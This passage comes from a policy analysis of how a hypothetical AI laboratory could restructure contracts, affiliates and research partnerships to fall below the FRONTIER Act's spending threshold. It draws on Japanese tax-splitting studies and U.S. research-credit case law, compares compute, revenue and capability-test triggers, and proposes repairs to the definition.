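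Many companies buy much less than that. A manufacturer whose purchases came to 65 percent of its sales would have owed 1.05 percent of sales under the ordinary method. The simpler method saved it 0.45 percent of sales, or about 2.3 million yen ($15,000) a year at the threshold. Above the threshold the saving disappeared, so a manufacturer with sales of 1 billion yen saved nothing as one company but about 4.5 million yen a year if split into two equal companies.

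Onji (2006), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, used a survey of publicly traded companies and their subsidiaries in Japan, with about 14,800 companies a year. He compared company sizes in the 1988 financial year, before the tax, with those in 1990, adjusting for changes in industry, region, age and workforce. The concentration of companies at the threshold rose by 12.4 percent, and the adjustment barely reduced that rise. Companies became less common between about 560 million and 1,080 million yen, the range where splitting a company in two saves the most.

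The strength of the pattern depends on how much the method smooths the data. The pattern disappears with heavy smoothing, is significant only at the 10 percent level with Onji's preferred setting, and becomes stronger with less smoothing. The same comparison for 1998 and 2000, when Japan no longer had a threshold at 500 million yen, showed no change. The journal version, Onji (2009), also reports clustering just below the threshold.

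Some companies could have ended up in the cluster simply by selling less, so Onji examined 7,619 subsidiaries that 1,842 parent companies founded between 1985 and 1998. Subsidiaries founded just after the tax began were 7.3 percentage points more likely to be small than those founded before the government announced it. He attributes to the tax between 10.7 and 12.7 percent of the subsidiaries founded from July 1988 to March 1991. Because he compared small new subsidiaries with large ones, Japan's investment boom of those years should not explain the result, unless it favoured small subsidiaries.

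Savings of $10,000 to $25,000 a year per company were enough to make corporate groups split. The effect was statistically significant for groups with small parents but not for those with large parents. Most of the splitting happened within a year and a half, and it was already slowing in late 1990, before the government cut the benefit. Onji attributes the slowdown to groups first separating the parts that were easiest to separate, often transport divisions, and then running out of easy ones.

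In November 1988, for example, as the tax bill was passing the lower house of parliament, the trucking group S-Line founded a subsidiary with the same address, telephone number and company representative as an existing one. Together the two had sales of 529 million yen, just over the threshold. Onji estimates that this and another new subsidiary helped the group save 14 million yen ($93,000) between 1989 and 1991. After the government reduced the benefit, S-Line merged one of the new companies back into the old one.

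Japan had a rule against artificial splits, but it was easy to avoid. The tax authority could count a new company together with its parent only if the parent had founded it with assets instead of cash and closely related parties held the shares. Even then, the two could be taxed separately in later years if they belonged to different industries. S-Line's new subsidiary shared a telephone number with its twin, but the two were legally unrelated because they had different industry classifications and the group held less than half of the new subsidiary's voting shares.

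The study covers only groups with publicly traded parents, so it misses small family firms that split. Industries that stood to save the most did not cluster more than others, though Onji had only rough figures for their savings. Splitting cost the government about 22 billion yen in 1990, just 3.4 percent of what it lost through its special treatment of small businesses. Most of the rest went to companies that really were small.

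### Why a laboratory is harder to divide

The FRONTIER Act would reward splitting more than the Japanese tax did. On the earlier guess of $15 million a year, its duties would cost Lab X about 2.8 percent of its yearly AI spending, whereas the Japanese manufacturer saved 0.45 percent of its sales. But a lab would be harder to split than a trucking group, which can put its depots into separate companies and keep operating. A frontier training run needs one cluster, one team and one set of weights, and whichever company carries it out is the frontier developer.

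The work that supports a training run is easier to separate than the run itself. Many laboratories already buy labelled data from other firms, so a data unit could become a company without much disruption. Evaluation and security units would be harder to spin off, because an evaluation unit needs access to unreleased models and a security unit needs access to nearly everything. Each additional company that holds a copy of the weights increases the risk of theft. If the new company also retrained the models, it might become a frontier developer itself, because the Act counts the computing used in both the original run and later modification.

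Staff would have to move too. If Lab X's managers ran both companies, a regulator using the small-business approach would have good evidence of control. If the companies had separate managers, Lab X would depend on an independent supplier that could raise its prices, work for competitors or accept a takeover offer. Lab X would also have to share its trade secrets with people it no longer employed. It could avoid these risks by keeping informal control through friendly directors and side agreements, but a court could discover them.

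Shared computers create a similar difficulty. If the new company runs its tests on Lab X's chips without paying, Lab X still bears the cost, which is still attributable to evaluation. If the new company pays rent, the rent counts as the new company's AI spending, not Lab X's, but Lab X's total does not fall because Lab X still paid for the chips.

A corporate group can pay more tax if it uses several companies. *Tax law asymmetries and income shifting*, a study of more than 1,700 Japanese corporate groups, starts from the extra tax a group pays when the law does not let it use one company's losses to reduce the tax on another's profits. American groups can combine their companies' results on one return only when a parent owns at least 80 percent of a subsidiary. A young laboratory with large losses would want to keep them in the company that will earn its future profits, which is a reason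 not to split its work among half-owned companies.

Legal liability gives groups reasons both for and against splitting off a risky activity. A separate company normally protects its owners from its debts, so some groups would split off the activity even if there were no threshold. But if the evaluation company missed a dangerous ability in a model, injured people could sue it along with Lab X, so it would need insurance or a promise from Lab X to cover its losses. Courts can also ignore the separation when two companies mix their money, staff and records. The more the two companies share to work efficiently, the weaker the liability protection and their claim to be unrelated become.

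### Lab X's sister company

Suppose that Lab X's three founders each own 18 percent of it and no other investor owns more than 5 percent. At the start of the 36-month period, the same shareholders set up a sister company, which they own in the same proportions, and put $150 million into it. The sister company does all of Lab X's data, security and evaluation work for free. The shareholders lose nothing, because Lab X receives whatever the sister company gives away.

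No shareholder owns 25 percent of either company, and Lab X owns no part of its sister. Under a majority test nobody controls both companies, and under the bank test the founders would control both only if regulators found that they acted together. Lab X could make the same argument under the July text of the FRONTIER Act and add that no intermediary exists. The research-credit rules would combine the two companies, since the same three people own 54 percent of each.

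The weak point of this arrangement is that the work is free. Tax law lets the government adjust prices between companies under common control. The test is actual control, which can include people acting together toward a common goal. The rules presume control when income has been shifted arbitrarily between companies, and $150 million of free work would be a fair example. If Lab X paid for the work instead, the payments would count as its own AI development spending.

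The effect on Lab X's total also depends on when it separates the unit. If Lab X had done the work itself and moved the unit out only now, the $150 million it had already incurred would stay in its total and drop out month by month over three years. If the unit had been an affiliate with its own funding, its past spending would drop out as soon as it stopped being an affiliate, because the Act applies the test afresh on the first day of each month. A company that expected to need this move would therefore put the unit into a separate company early.

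The same trick would work better on the Act's $50 million revenue test. If Lab X licensed its model for $49 million to an unaffiliated sales company, and that company collected the $450 million that customers pay over the period, Lab X would leave the tier however much it spent. But Lab X relies on customers' payments to fund research, and its investors would have to replace the lost income, so it moves only the unit.

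| Item | With credits at zero | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $300 million | $300 million |
| Rented compute | $250 million | $250 million |
| Its own chips | $300 million | $300 million |
| Data, security and evaluation | $150 million | $0 |
| Work by a partner laboratory | $150 million | $150 million |
| **Total** | **$1,150 million** | **$1,000 million** |

Lab X now reports exactly $1,000 million, so it is still covered, but one dollar less would put it below the threshold. A company with the same mix of costs and a true total just under $1.6 billion would not be covered.

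## Research done by partners and contractors

Lab X now reports exactly $1,000 million, and the only row of its budget it has not changed is the $150 million of work by a partner laboratory. The rules on affiliates do not cover this work, because the partner is an independent company that Lab X does not control. When independent companies share the work on a model, each company's total under the FRONTIER Act includes only its own part.

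### Ways of sharing the work

Independent companies already train models together for ordinary commercial reasons. Microsoft and Nvidia jointly trained a language model with 530 billion weights in 2021, and the French developer Mistral built a smaller one with Nvidia in 2024. Training each model took far fewer than 10^26 operations. The table applies the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives to six kinds of arrangement.

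| Arrangement | Who pays | Who owns the result | Whose total the money enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract training | The sponsor | Usually the sponsor | The sponsor's (its fee) and the contractor's (its costs) |
| Joint venture company | The partners, by buying shares | The venture, which licenses the partners | The venture's, and perhaps the partners' |
| Consortium without a company | Each member, for its own part | All members | Each member's, for its own part |
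| Licensed base model, trained further | The licensee, through a fee and its own training | The first developer owns the base, the licensee its own version | Each company's, for what it spent |
| Learning from another model's outputs | The learner, through the price of the outputs | The learner | The learner's, for that price only |
| Hiring a team and licensing its technology | The hiring company | The original company, with a licence to the hirer | The hirer's, for the fee and later salaries |

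When one company pays another to train a model, the sponsor's fee and the contractor's spending on wages and computing are both amounts incurred for AI development, so the same work counts once in each company's total. The sponsor would struggle to argue that it trained nothing, because the Act also covers an entity that "initiated the training of" a frontier model. A customer that licenses a finished model has a stronger argument, since it neither trained the model nor initiated its training. A sponsor might therefore disguise its order as the purchase of a finished model, for instance by agreeing on the price informally and signing only when the model is complete.

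A joint venture may avoid regulation by staying under the $50 million revenue threshold. Suppose three laboratories each own a third of a company that trains a model, and each receives a free licence. The venture spends more than $1 billion but has no revenue, because it sells nothing and its shareholders' contributions are capital. If no partner controls the venture, the partners' revenue doesn't count toward its threshold either. It is less clear whether the contributions count toward the partners' own spending totals. They pay for shares, but a court could find them attributable to AI development.

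When one company licenses a base model from another, the duties can fall on the company that spent less. Suppose company A spends $900 million on a model trained with 0.9 × 10^26 operations. Company B licenses it for $50 million and spends $100 million on a further 0.3 × 10^26. The Act counts the original run plus any later training "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so B's version totals 1.2 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier model, while A's is not. B becomes a frontier developer after spending $150 million, and A has no duties despite spending six times as much.

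SB 1047 had a separate test for further training. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that a model made by fine-tuning a covered model was also covered if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million at market prices. That test would not have covered B, because A's model was never covered.

If A published its weights, B would pay nothing for them. Casper and colleagues would leave free, openly available resources out of a developer's count, because their cost is often impossible to trace and anyone can use them. A developer could exploit this by publishing a half-finished model and then finishing it without counting the earlier spending. They suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before the project began. They also treat companies in a formal partnership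 as one developer, so A and B could not avoid the threshold by passing a model back and forth under a contract, though an informal understanding would be harder to catch.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, lets a firm benefit from another laboratory's spending without a research contract. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), two trillion tokens of answers cost $20 million. Only that $20 million counts toward the buyer's total, even if the other laboratory spent $1 billion on the model. The buyer knows exactly what it paid but usually cannot tell how much computing the answers took, which is one reason Casper and colleagues want separate thresholds for cost and compute. Many laboratories forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, so the method works best between friendly companies.

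A firm that hires a start-up's team and licenses its technology, instead of buying the company, can avoid having to count the start-up's past spending as its own. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence. Had it bought the company, Inflection would have become an affiliate, and a law like the FRONTIER Act could have added Inflection's spending over the previous 36 months to Microsoft's. The addition would make no difference to Microsoft, but it could matter to a laboratory that had spent $800 million and wanted a start-up that had spent $300 million. Britain's competition authority treated the Inflection deal as a merger because the team and the technology had moved together, although it allowed the deal. A law with a spending threshold could likewise count a start-up's past spending when its team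 and technology move together.

### The funded-research rule

Since Congress created the research tax credit in 1981, the United States has needed rules for which company may count shared research. Section 41, in the U.S. Code's *Credit for increasing research activities*, excludes research "to the extent funded" by someone else. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Qualified research for taxable years beginning before January 1, 1986* gives the details and still governs funded research despite its title. Which company may count the research depends on who loses money if it fails and who may use the results.

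A company that does research for a customer can count its costs only if it keeps substantial rights in the results, and a right that it must pay to use is not enough. It then subtracts from those costs whatever the customer must pay regardless of the outcome. It does not subtract money that the customer owes only if the research succeeds, because that money is payment for the product.

Under the IRS's *Qualified research expenses*, a customer counts 65 percent of its payment to a contractor as a research expense if it signed the agreement before the research began, has a right to the results and must pay even if the research fails. The rate is 75 percent for payments to certain nonprofit research consortia that work for several unrelated companies.

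Suppose a customer agrees to pay a laboratory $120 million for research that costs the laboratory $126 million in qualifying expenses, and the research succeeds. The customer may use the results in every case.

| Terms of the contract | Customer counts | Laboratory counts |
|---|---|---|
| Payment due regardless; laboratory keeps no rights | $78 million | Nothing |
| Payment due regardless; laboratory keeps rights | $78 million | $6 million |
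| Payment due only on success; laboratory keeps rights | Nothing | $126 million |
| Payment due only on success; laboratory keeps no rights | Nothing | Nothing |

In the last case, neither company counts the research. Courts had called the two sides of the rule mirror images, and an article in Tax Notes describes this case as the point where "the mirror seems to crack". For a tax credit, the gap only reduces what the government pays out. Under a spending trigger, two companies could remove $126 million of research from both their totals by choosing a contract that fits this case.

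Copying the 65 percent rate into a spending trigger would also be a problem, because a company that moved $300 million of its own research to a contractor would count only $195 million. Under the credit, the customer and the laboratory both want to count the research, so a claim by one tends to expose a claim by the other. Under a spending trigger, each would want the other to count it, and they could assign it to whichever was further below the threshold.

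### How courts decide who bears the risk

The leading case on risk is the Federal Circuit's *Fairchild Industries v. United States* (1996). Fairchild developed a training aircraft for the US Air Force at a fixed price, and the Air Force advanced money during the work. By the time Congress cancelled the aircraft, Fairchild had spent $216 million on development, of which the Air Force paid $120.6 million. The tax authority therefore treated 55.8 percent of Fairchild's research as funded.

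The appeals court disagreed, because Fairchild would have had to return the advances for any part that failed. The test was "who bears the research costs upon failure" under the contract. It did not matter that Fairchild expected to succeed or that the Air Force was funding the work in the meantime.

The Federal Circuit also dealt with ownership in *Lockheed Martin Corporation v. United States* (2000). The government could use and disclose most of the technical data from Lockheed's missile and rocket research. But Lockheed could also use the results in its own business without paying, which the court held was a substantial right. "The right to use is not a zero-sum game", it wrote. By that reasoning, several partners could each hold substantial rights in one AI model.

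Recent court decisions have made it harder for contractors to show that they bore the risk. In the Eighth Circuit's *Meyer, Borgman & Johnson, Inc. v. Commissioner* (2024), an engineering firm lost about $190,000 in tax credits for its building designs. Its contracts required professional care and compliance with building codes, but did not make payment depend on the success of the research.

The U.S. Tax Court's *Smith v. Commissioner* (2026) concerned architects of very tall buildings. For a group of three towers in Dubai, the client agreed to pay about $298 million in monthly instalments as the work progressed. KPMG's *U.S. Tax Court* (2026) reports that in two of six sample projects, the client had taken all the substantial rights. In the other four, payment depended on progress instead of success, so the firm can count only costs above what the client paid. The court also upheld the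 funded-research regulations against a challenge based on *Loper Bright*, so detailed official rules on who counts shared research can survive legal challenges, at least when they are as old as these.

A company that knows the rule can choose the result when it drafts the contract. The regulations limit this by applying the test to "all agreements (not only research contracts)" between the parties, so a separate promise to pay after a failure would count. Even so, applying the test can take a lot of information. In one IRS ruling, a developer had set up a subsidiary to own a new system and sold shares to outside investors, partly to shift the financial risk. The IRS treated the down payment as funding but lacked the facts to decide whether the developer had kept substantial rights, which determined how to treat the later payments.

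### Research partnerships of the 1980s and 1990s

Drug and technology companies once paid for a good deal of research through separate entities. In 1982, for example, the biotechnology company Genentech raised about $55 million from investors through a partnership that paid for clinical trials.

A typical vehicle collected money from outside investors and hired the sponsor to do the research. If the sponsor spent $50 million of its own money, its profit fell by $50 million. If it spent the vehicle's money, it recorded $50 million of contract income, which offset the cost and left its profit unchanged. The arrangement also added no debt to the sponsor's balance sheet, as a loan would have, because the investors had no right to repayment if the research failed. The sponsor usually kept an option to buy the results.

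Beatty, Berger and Magliolo (1995), in *Motives for Forming Research-and-Development Financing Organizations*, studied why companies used these organizations, which could be limited partnerships or corporations. They compared them with convertible debt, which lenders can exchange for shares. The organizations offered tax and reporting benefits, but this financing was more expensive because outside investors knew less about the research than the sponsor did and could not easily check the sponsor's effort. Reporting benefits related to debt affected the decision, but those related to shareholders did not.

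Lenders often require a borrower to keep its debt below a fixed ratio, so a likely explanation is that sponsors near such a limit valued financing that added no debt. A loan limit resembles a coverage threshold because the company calculates the number from its own books and is worse off if it crosses the limit. The study is therefore some evidence that companies will place research in another entity to protect a reported number. It does not separate that motive from others, since investors in the vehicles also received tax deductions and took on real risk.

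Accounting rules have partly addressed the problem since 1982 by requiring a sponsor to record a debt if it must repay the investors whatever the outcome. This is close to the tax test of who bears the loss. In 1986 Congress restricted the tax losses that passive investors could claim, and the partnerships lost much of their appeal. Some companies turned to separate corporations instead. In 1993, for example, the drug company Alza put $250 million into a new research company and gave the shares to its own shareholders.

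In 1999, American accounting rule-makers required sponsors in deals of that kind to record the research as their own expense as the work went on. Lab X's sister company resembles those deals, except that the shareholders supplied the money themselves. The energy company Enron later collapsed with debts hidden in separate entities. After that, a 2003 rule made companies include such an entity in their accounts if they would bear most of its losses, even if they didn't hold a majority of the votes.

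The method that kept research costs from reducing a sponsor's profits would not lower its total spending under the FRONTIER Act. The sponsor did the research itself, so it still paid the scientists, and income from investors does not reduce what a company has "paid or incurred". The total would fall only if the vehicle did the work or hired another company to do it.

### Three partners, one model

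Suppose three independent laboratories each spend $400 million on a model that all three may use. One supplies the computing, another the data and the third the staff, and none spends much else on AI. The model takes more than 10^26 operations to train. A single company that spent the full $1.2 billion would be in the large tier, but none of the three is. Each is probably still a frontier developer, but none has to write a framework or hire an auditor.

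The result depends on whether the law counts spending by payer, by owner or by model. The table compares these methods for the three partners, for a sponsor that hires a contractor, and for one company with several smaller models.

| Case | By payer | By owner | By model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three partners spend $400 million each and all own the model | $400 million each | $1,200 million each | $1,200 million each |
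| A sponsor pays a contractor $1,200 million, which the contractor spends in full, and keeps all rights | $1,200 million each | $1,200 million for the sponsor, nothing for the contractor | $1,200 million each |
| One company spends $200 million on each of six models | $1,200 million | $1,200 million | $200 million per model |

The July text counts by payer. This double-counts contract work but misses the three partners.

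If three partners split the cost of a $1.2 billion model equally, a rule that counted the full cost toward each owner would cover them, but it would count $3.6 billion in total. Dividing the cost by ownership share would avoid counting the same spending more than once, but each partner would again count only $400 million. A rule that counted the full cost toward each owner would also have to distinguish owners from customers, since every customer has some right to use the model. A reasonable test would be whether a firm has the right to hold the weights and train them further.

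Counting by model assigns a model's whole cost to every company that helped train it. A firm that supplied $5 million of data would face the same duties as the main partners unless the law set a minimum share. If the partners spent $300 million on methods for one model and reused them in the next, that money would count toward both. Counting by model also misses the total spending of a company with six models, which is what Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted the law to measure.

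Tax law divides a joint venture's research spending by each partner's share. In the IRS's example, two computer makers with 30 percent each and an investment bank with 40 percent spend $100 on developing a supercomputer. All three can use the results, and the venture has no existing business in the field. Each computer maker counts $30, and nobody counts the bank's $40, because the bank could not have claimed the research credit itself. If the bank's share is 80 percent for the first two years, each computer maker counts $10. Under such a rule, two laboratories could build the $1.2 billion model with an investment fund that holds 80 percent, and each laboratory would report $120 million. The other $960 million would be in no laboratory's total.

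Casper and colleagues would treat formal partners as one developer, which would put the joint project at $1.2 billion. A law would still need to specify which partner writes the framework and whether each partner's unrelated spending counts toward the total. Casper and colleagues accept that crowdsourced projects would need more detailed rules.

Staying under the threshold would rarely justify such a partnership by itself. By the earlier guess, the duties cost $15 million a year, while each partner must give two rivals equal rights in a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Competition authorities may also object when rivals cooperate. Companies that want to work together anyway are more likely to use a consortium this way, because they lose little by choosing it over a jointly controlled company.

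### Lab X's partner

Under their original contract, Lab X would pay the partner laboratory $150 million over the 36 months for research on training methods. Suppose that, at the start of the period, they instead sign a contract under which the partner pays for the work with its own investors' money, owns the results and licenses them to Lab X. Lab X's total falls by $150 million, and the partner's total stays the same because it would have incurred those costs either way.

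The partner needs a reason to agree. A licence fee paid during the period would probably count as Lab X's AI spending, so the companies would prefer a royalty on later sales. A royalty of 10 percent on Lab X's revenue of $150 million a year would take ten years to cover the partner's costs. The partner may instead want the right to use Lab X's own models, or shares in Lab X, which would raise the same valuation problem as cloud credits.

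The tax rule would support Lab X if the partner bore the risk, because Lab X would then be paying for a useful result, and the partner, which keeps its rights, would count the research as its own. A guaranteed minimum royalty, or a promise to buy the partner if the work failed, would move the risk back to Lab X. The July text has no rule on risk, so the government would have to persuade a court that either arrangement meant Lab X had incurred the cost. If Lab X were the partner's main source of income, the government could also argue that Lab X controlled the partner.

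| Item | After the split | With the partner paying |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $300 million | $300 million |
| Rented compute | $250 million | $250 million |
| Its own chips | $300 million | $300 million |
| Data, security and evaluation | $0 | $0 |
| Work by a partner laboratory | $150 million | $0 |
| **Total** | **$1,000 million** | **$850 million** |

Lab X is now narrowly out of the large tier, and a company with the same mix of costs could leave that tier even with a true total of up to about $1.88 billion. If a court valued the cloud credits at their market price of $150 million instead of zero, Lab X's total would return to exactly $1 billion, and the duties would apply.

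## Which definitions resist manipulation

Lab X reduced its reported total to $850 million without cancelling any experiments. A different definition might have prevented this, and four criteria help identify which one. The number a law uses should require few judgement calls to calculate. Someone outside the company should also record it, so that a regulator can compare the two records. The company should have to give up something it values, such as research or customers, to lower the number. The number should also exclude safety work, or companies near the threshold will have a reason to do less of it.

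The criteria cover only resistance to manipulation, so a measure can meet all of them and still pick out the wrong companies. For example, a threshold based on the year a company was founded would be almost impossible to cheat but useless. The table gives rough judgements of five measures that legislators have used or considered.

| Measure | Few judgement calls | Outsiders record it | Costly to lower | Leaves safety work alone | Best defence |
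|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI development spending | Poor | Partly | Poor on paper, good in reality | Poor | Rises before a company has a product |
| Revenue | Good | Good | Good | Good | Auditors already check it |
| Training compute | Fair | Partly | Fair, and getting worse | Fair | A developer knows it before training starts |
| Compute at market prices | Fair | Mostly | Fair | Fair | Treats cash, credits and owned chips alike |
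| Capability tests | Poor | Only if the government runs them | Fair | Poor if the company runs them | Measures the danger itself |

Revenue is the hardest definition to manipulate, because every sale leaves a matching record with a customer and a company that lowers its revenue usually gives up money. Chen and colleagues found no sign that Chinese manufacturers under-reported their sales to qualify for a tax cut, probably because tax officials held invoices from both buyers and sellers. Firms can still avoid revenue thresholds, as Japanese groups did by splitting companies to stay under one. The main objection, though, is that revenue measures the wrong thing, since a laboratory can train several dangerous models before it sells anything.

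Spending is the easiest measure to manipulate on paper, because so much depends on which costs count as "attributable to" AI development. But the underlying activity is very hard to shrink. Lab X would have to cancel more than $600 million of research, and the banking estimates suggest that few companies would do that to escape an audit. Nearly all the manipulation is therefore in how firms report their spending, and better wording in the definition and better checks can reduce it.

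### Training compute after Anthropic's statement

Compute once seemed the hardest of these numbers to lower. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* lists as advantages that a developer can estimate it before training begins and that a regulator can measure and verify it. The measure also relied on the assumption that a developer could cut compute only by building a weaker model.

That assumption no longer holds. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification by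 Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. A reply to the post points out that the largest Claude models may still have used more.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would treat Anthropic as a frontier developer if even one of its models exceeded 10^26 operations. The definition covers any entity that "has trained" such a model and has no exit provision, so a company that trains one stays covered. The duties, however, mostly attach to individual models. A developer owes a transparency report only when it deploys a frontier model, and a large developer's framework has to cover only its frontier models. Most of the 2026 Claude releases would have fallen outside both duties. A laboratory that matched those releases in quality and cost, but never trained a model above the threshold, would be outside the Act however much it spent.

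The models fell below the threshold because training methods improved, and nothing in the statement suggests that Anthropic kept its training runs small for legal reasons. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could use the same methods with little loss of ability, which is why the table marks compute as getting worse.

Legislators could count the compute behind a whole project instead of one model. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. At that ratio, a company whose final runs totalled 0.9 × 10^26 operations would have used roughly 9 × 10^26 on all its research. A wider count would bring efficient developers back in, but somebody would have to decide which experiments belong to which project. Lowering the threshold would be simpler, but the July text bars the regulator from doing so. The Canary Institute's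 *Congress moves at tech pace* proposes letting the regulator lower it.

### Market prices and capability tests

Under a market-price rule, the form of the contract doesn't matter. Suppose a law counted the market value of all the computing a company used for AI development. Lab X rented $350 million of computing for cash, and its cloud credits bought computing worth $150 million. If the chips it owns would have cost $225 million to rent over the 36 months, its total is $725 million. Renaming staff, valuing the credits at zero and spreading the cost of the chips would not change that total. Only the switch from working hours to clock hours on the shared cluster would lower it, to $625 million, which is still above a $500 million threshold.

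This approach requires new judgement calls about which published prices to use. It also ignores salaries, so a company with many researchers and few chips would look smaller than it is.

Capability tests are meant to measure the abilities that worry lawmakers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered any model that could reasonably be expected to match one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This would probably have included the efficient Claude models that a plain compute test misses. California legislators later replaced that wording with the $100 million cost test, which narrowed the bill.

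Somebody has to choose the tests, though, and the company usually knows best how to make its model do well or badly on them. It can stop testing before a model shows its full ability. If a bad result brings legal duties, the company also has a reason not to test, which discourages safety work more than a spending trigger does. Government testing would remove that problem. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone uses them, as Hashim and colleagues describe, but the evaluators would first need to know which companies to enter.

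A newer candidate is pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training turns it into an assistant. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan's article responds to him and weighs the measure's advantages and drawbacks. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect later reinforcement learning, so a developer could stop pretraining at the agreed limit and then use reinforcement learning to improve its model. The laboratory also calculates its own loss figure.

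### Lab X under a loose trigger

If the law covers any company that "spends at least $1,000 million on AI development" and defines none of those words, Lab X has five ways to lower its total. The table lists each one with a finding from another field.

| Move | Removes | What firms did elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming staff and shared computing | $200 million | Chinese firms relabelled about 24 percent of reported research (Chen and colleagues) |
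| Counting chips by depreciation | $120 million | Up to 13 European banks avoided tougher treatment by shrinking at year-end (Garcia and colleagues) |
| Valuing cloud credits at zero | $250 million | No study; FTC staff found AI developers committed to spending investors' money on the investors' own clouds |
| Moving data, security and evaluation to a sister company | $150 million | Clustering at a Japanese tax threshold rose by 12.4 percent (Onji) |
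| Having a partner pay for research | $150 million | Sponsors used research vehicles partly for reasons related to reported debt (Beatty and colleagues) |

All five together remove $870 million and leave a total of $730 million. Any four are enough to stay below the trigger, since Lab X would still report only $980 million without the largest, the cloud credits. Three are not enough, because even the largest three remove only $600 million. That leaves exactly $1,000 million, and the trigger covers a company that spends "at least" that much.

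The result is fragile because Lab X can defend only about half of its $100 million staff reduction. With that correction, renaming removes $150 million, and Lab X now needs the credits to stay under the threshold. If a regulator also valued the credits at their market price of $150 million, using them would remove only $100 million, and Lab X would need all five moves to succeed.

A vague trigger is therefore not as weak as it looks, at least against a company this far above the threshold. But a company with true spending of $1,100 million would need only one of the moves to get under it.

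### Lab X under the July text

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives blocks one of the five ways firms could reclassify spending, leaves two partly or wholly open, and has too little detail to show whether the other two would work.

| Move | Result under the July text | Removes |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming staff and shared computing | Survives in part. A split by clock hours is defensible; renaming all fifty engineers is not | $150 million |
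| Counting chips by depreciation | Fails. The text disregards whether a company capitalises a cost | Nothing |
| Valuing cloud credits at zero | Unclear. The text has no rule for payments other than cash | Nothing to $250 million |
| Sister company | Unclear. The text does not define control, and its wording on intermediaries is faulty | Nothing or $150 million |
| Partner pays for research | Survives if the partner really bears the risk | $150 million |

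Lab X's total therefore depends on two open legal questions. In millions of dollars, it comes to:

| Value of the credits | Sister company is an affiliate | Sister company is not an affiliate |
|---|---|---|
| Face value | 1,300 | 1,150 |
| Market price | 1,200 | 1,050 |
| Zero | 1,050 | 900 |

Lab X stays under the threshold in only one of six cases, where its treatment of both the credits and the sister company is accepted. The argument for valuing the credits at zero is weak if Lab X gave shares for them.

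Waiting would help Lab X more than reclassifying its spending. Its $300 million chip purchase drops out of the 36-month count at the next monthly test, so every figure in the table will fall by that amount if Lab X buys no replacements. It would then be covered only on the strictest reading, at exactly $1,000 million.

A laboratory with almost no revenue has no need to reclassify its spending, because it stays out of both higher tiers however much it spends. *Congress moves at tech pace* credits the July bill with fixing what it calls the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence has raised billions of dollars and published almost nothing about its work. The fix applies only to the lowest tier, which has no revenue test, so such a laboratory would still need no framework or auditor until it began to sell something.

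### Repairs to the definition

Joining the spending and revenue tests with "or" instead of "and" would easily fix the revenue gap. A company would then have to get below both thresholds to escape regulation, not just the easier one. If it had a 50 percent chance of getting below the spending threshold and an independent 20 percent chance of getting below the revenue threshold, its chance of escaping would be 10 percent under "or", compared with 60 percent under "and".

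Replacing "and" with "or" would also require changing the numbers. At the present revenue figure, a frontier developer with sales of about $17 million a year would need an audit however little it spent. A revenue figure of $500 million a year, as in the state laws, would avoid that, though it would cover large retailers that had trained a single frontier model. Replacing the "and" between spending and compute is more useful after Anthropic's disclosure, but also more awkward. The July definition counts spending on any kind of AI, so a carmaker with a $1 billion self-driving programme would fall into the large tier. The law would need to count only spending on general-purpose models, which adds another boundary that could be disputed.

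Multi-year totals already limit window dressing, but they also need a rule for when a company leaves its tier. American bank regulators keep a large bank under stricter standards until its assets have stayed below the threshold for four quarters in a row. An AI law could keep a company in its tier for two years after its total fell below the threshold. The laboratory that buys chips every five years and drops out for the last two would be covered throughout, and so would Lab X after its chips left the count. However, companies that had genuinely shrunk would pay for audits of work they had mostly stopped doing.

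Counting spending by model would stop the three partners who each spend $400 million on one system from staying under a threshold by splitting the cost. A workable version would add a project's whole cost to the total of every company that paid at least a tenth of it and is allowed to hold the model's weights and train them further. A firm that supplied $5 million of data to a $1,200 million project would not have the project's cost added to its total. The rule would have to be used alongside a company-wide total, and partners would have to tell each other what they had spent, which rivals may not want to do.

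Designation lets an official cover a company that falls below a numerical threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, but the European Commission can also designate a model below that line based on its size, training data, test results and number of users. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, works similarly. In April 2024, after an investigation of about eight months, the Commission designated Apple's iPad operating system although it had too few end users to meet the threshold.

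A company can challenge its designation in court. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress let a council of regulators designate insurers and other financial companies for stricter supervision. The council designated the insurer MetLife in 2014, MetLife sued, and a federal judge cancelled the designation in 2016. An AI company could do the same, and the law might not apply to it during the case. Discretion also lets officials favour or punish particular companies. A narrow power, limited to frontier developers within, say, 30 percent of a threshold, would reduce both risks and still cover most companies in Lab X's position.

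Two smaller changes would prevent much of the manipulation. If the Act counted computing that a company gets without paying cash, and valued it at market prices, Lab X's best case would rise from $900 million to $1,050 million. If it defined affiliates to include companies with substantially the same owners, the best case would rise by the same amount. Either change alone would keep Lab X in the large tier until its chips were no longer counted.

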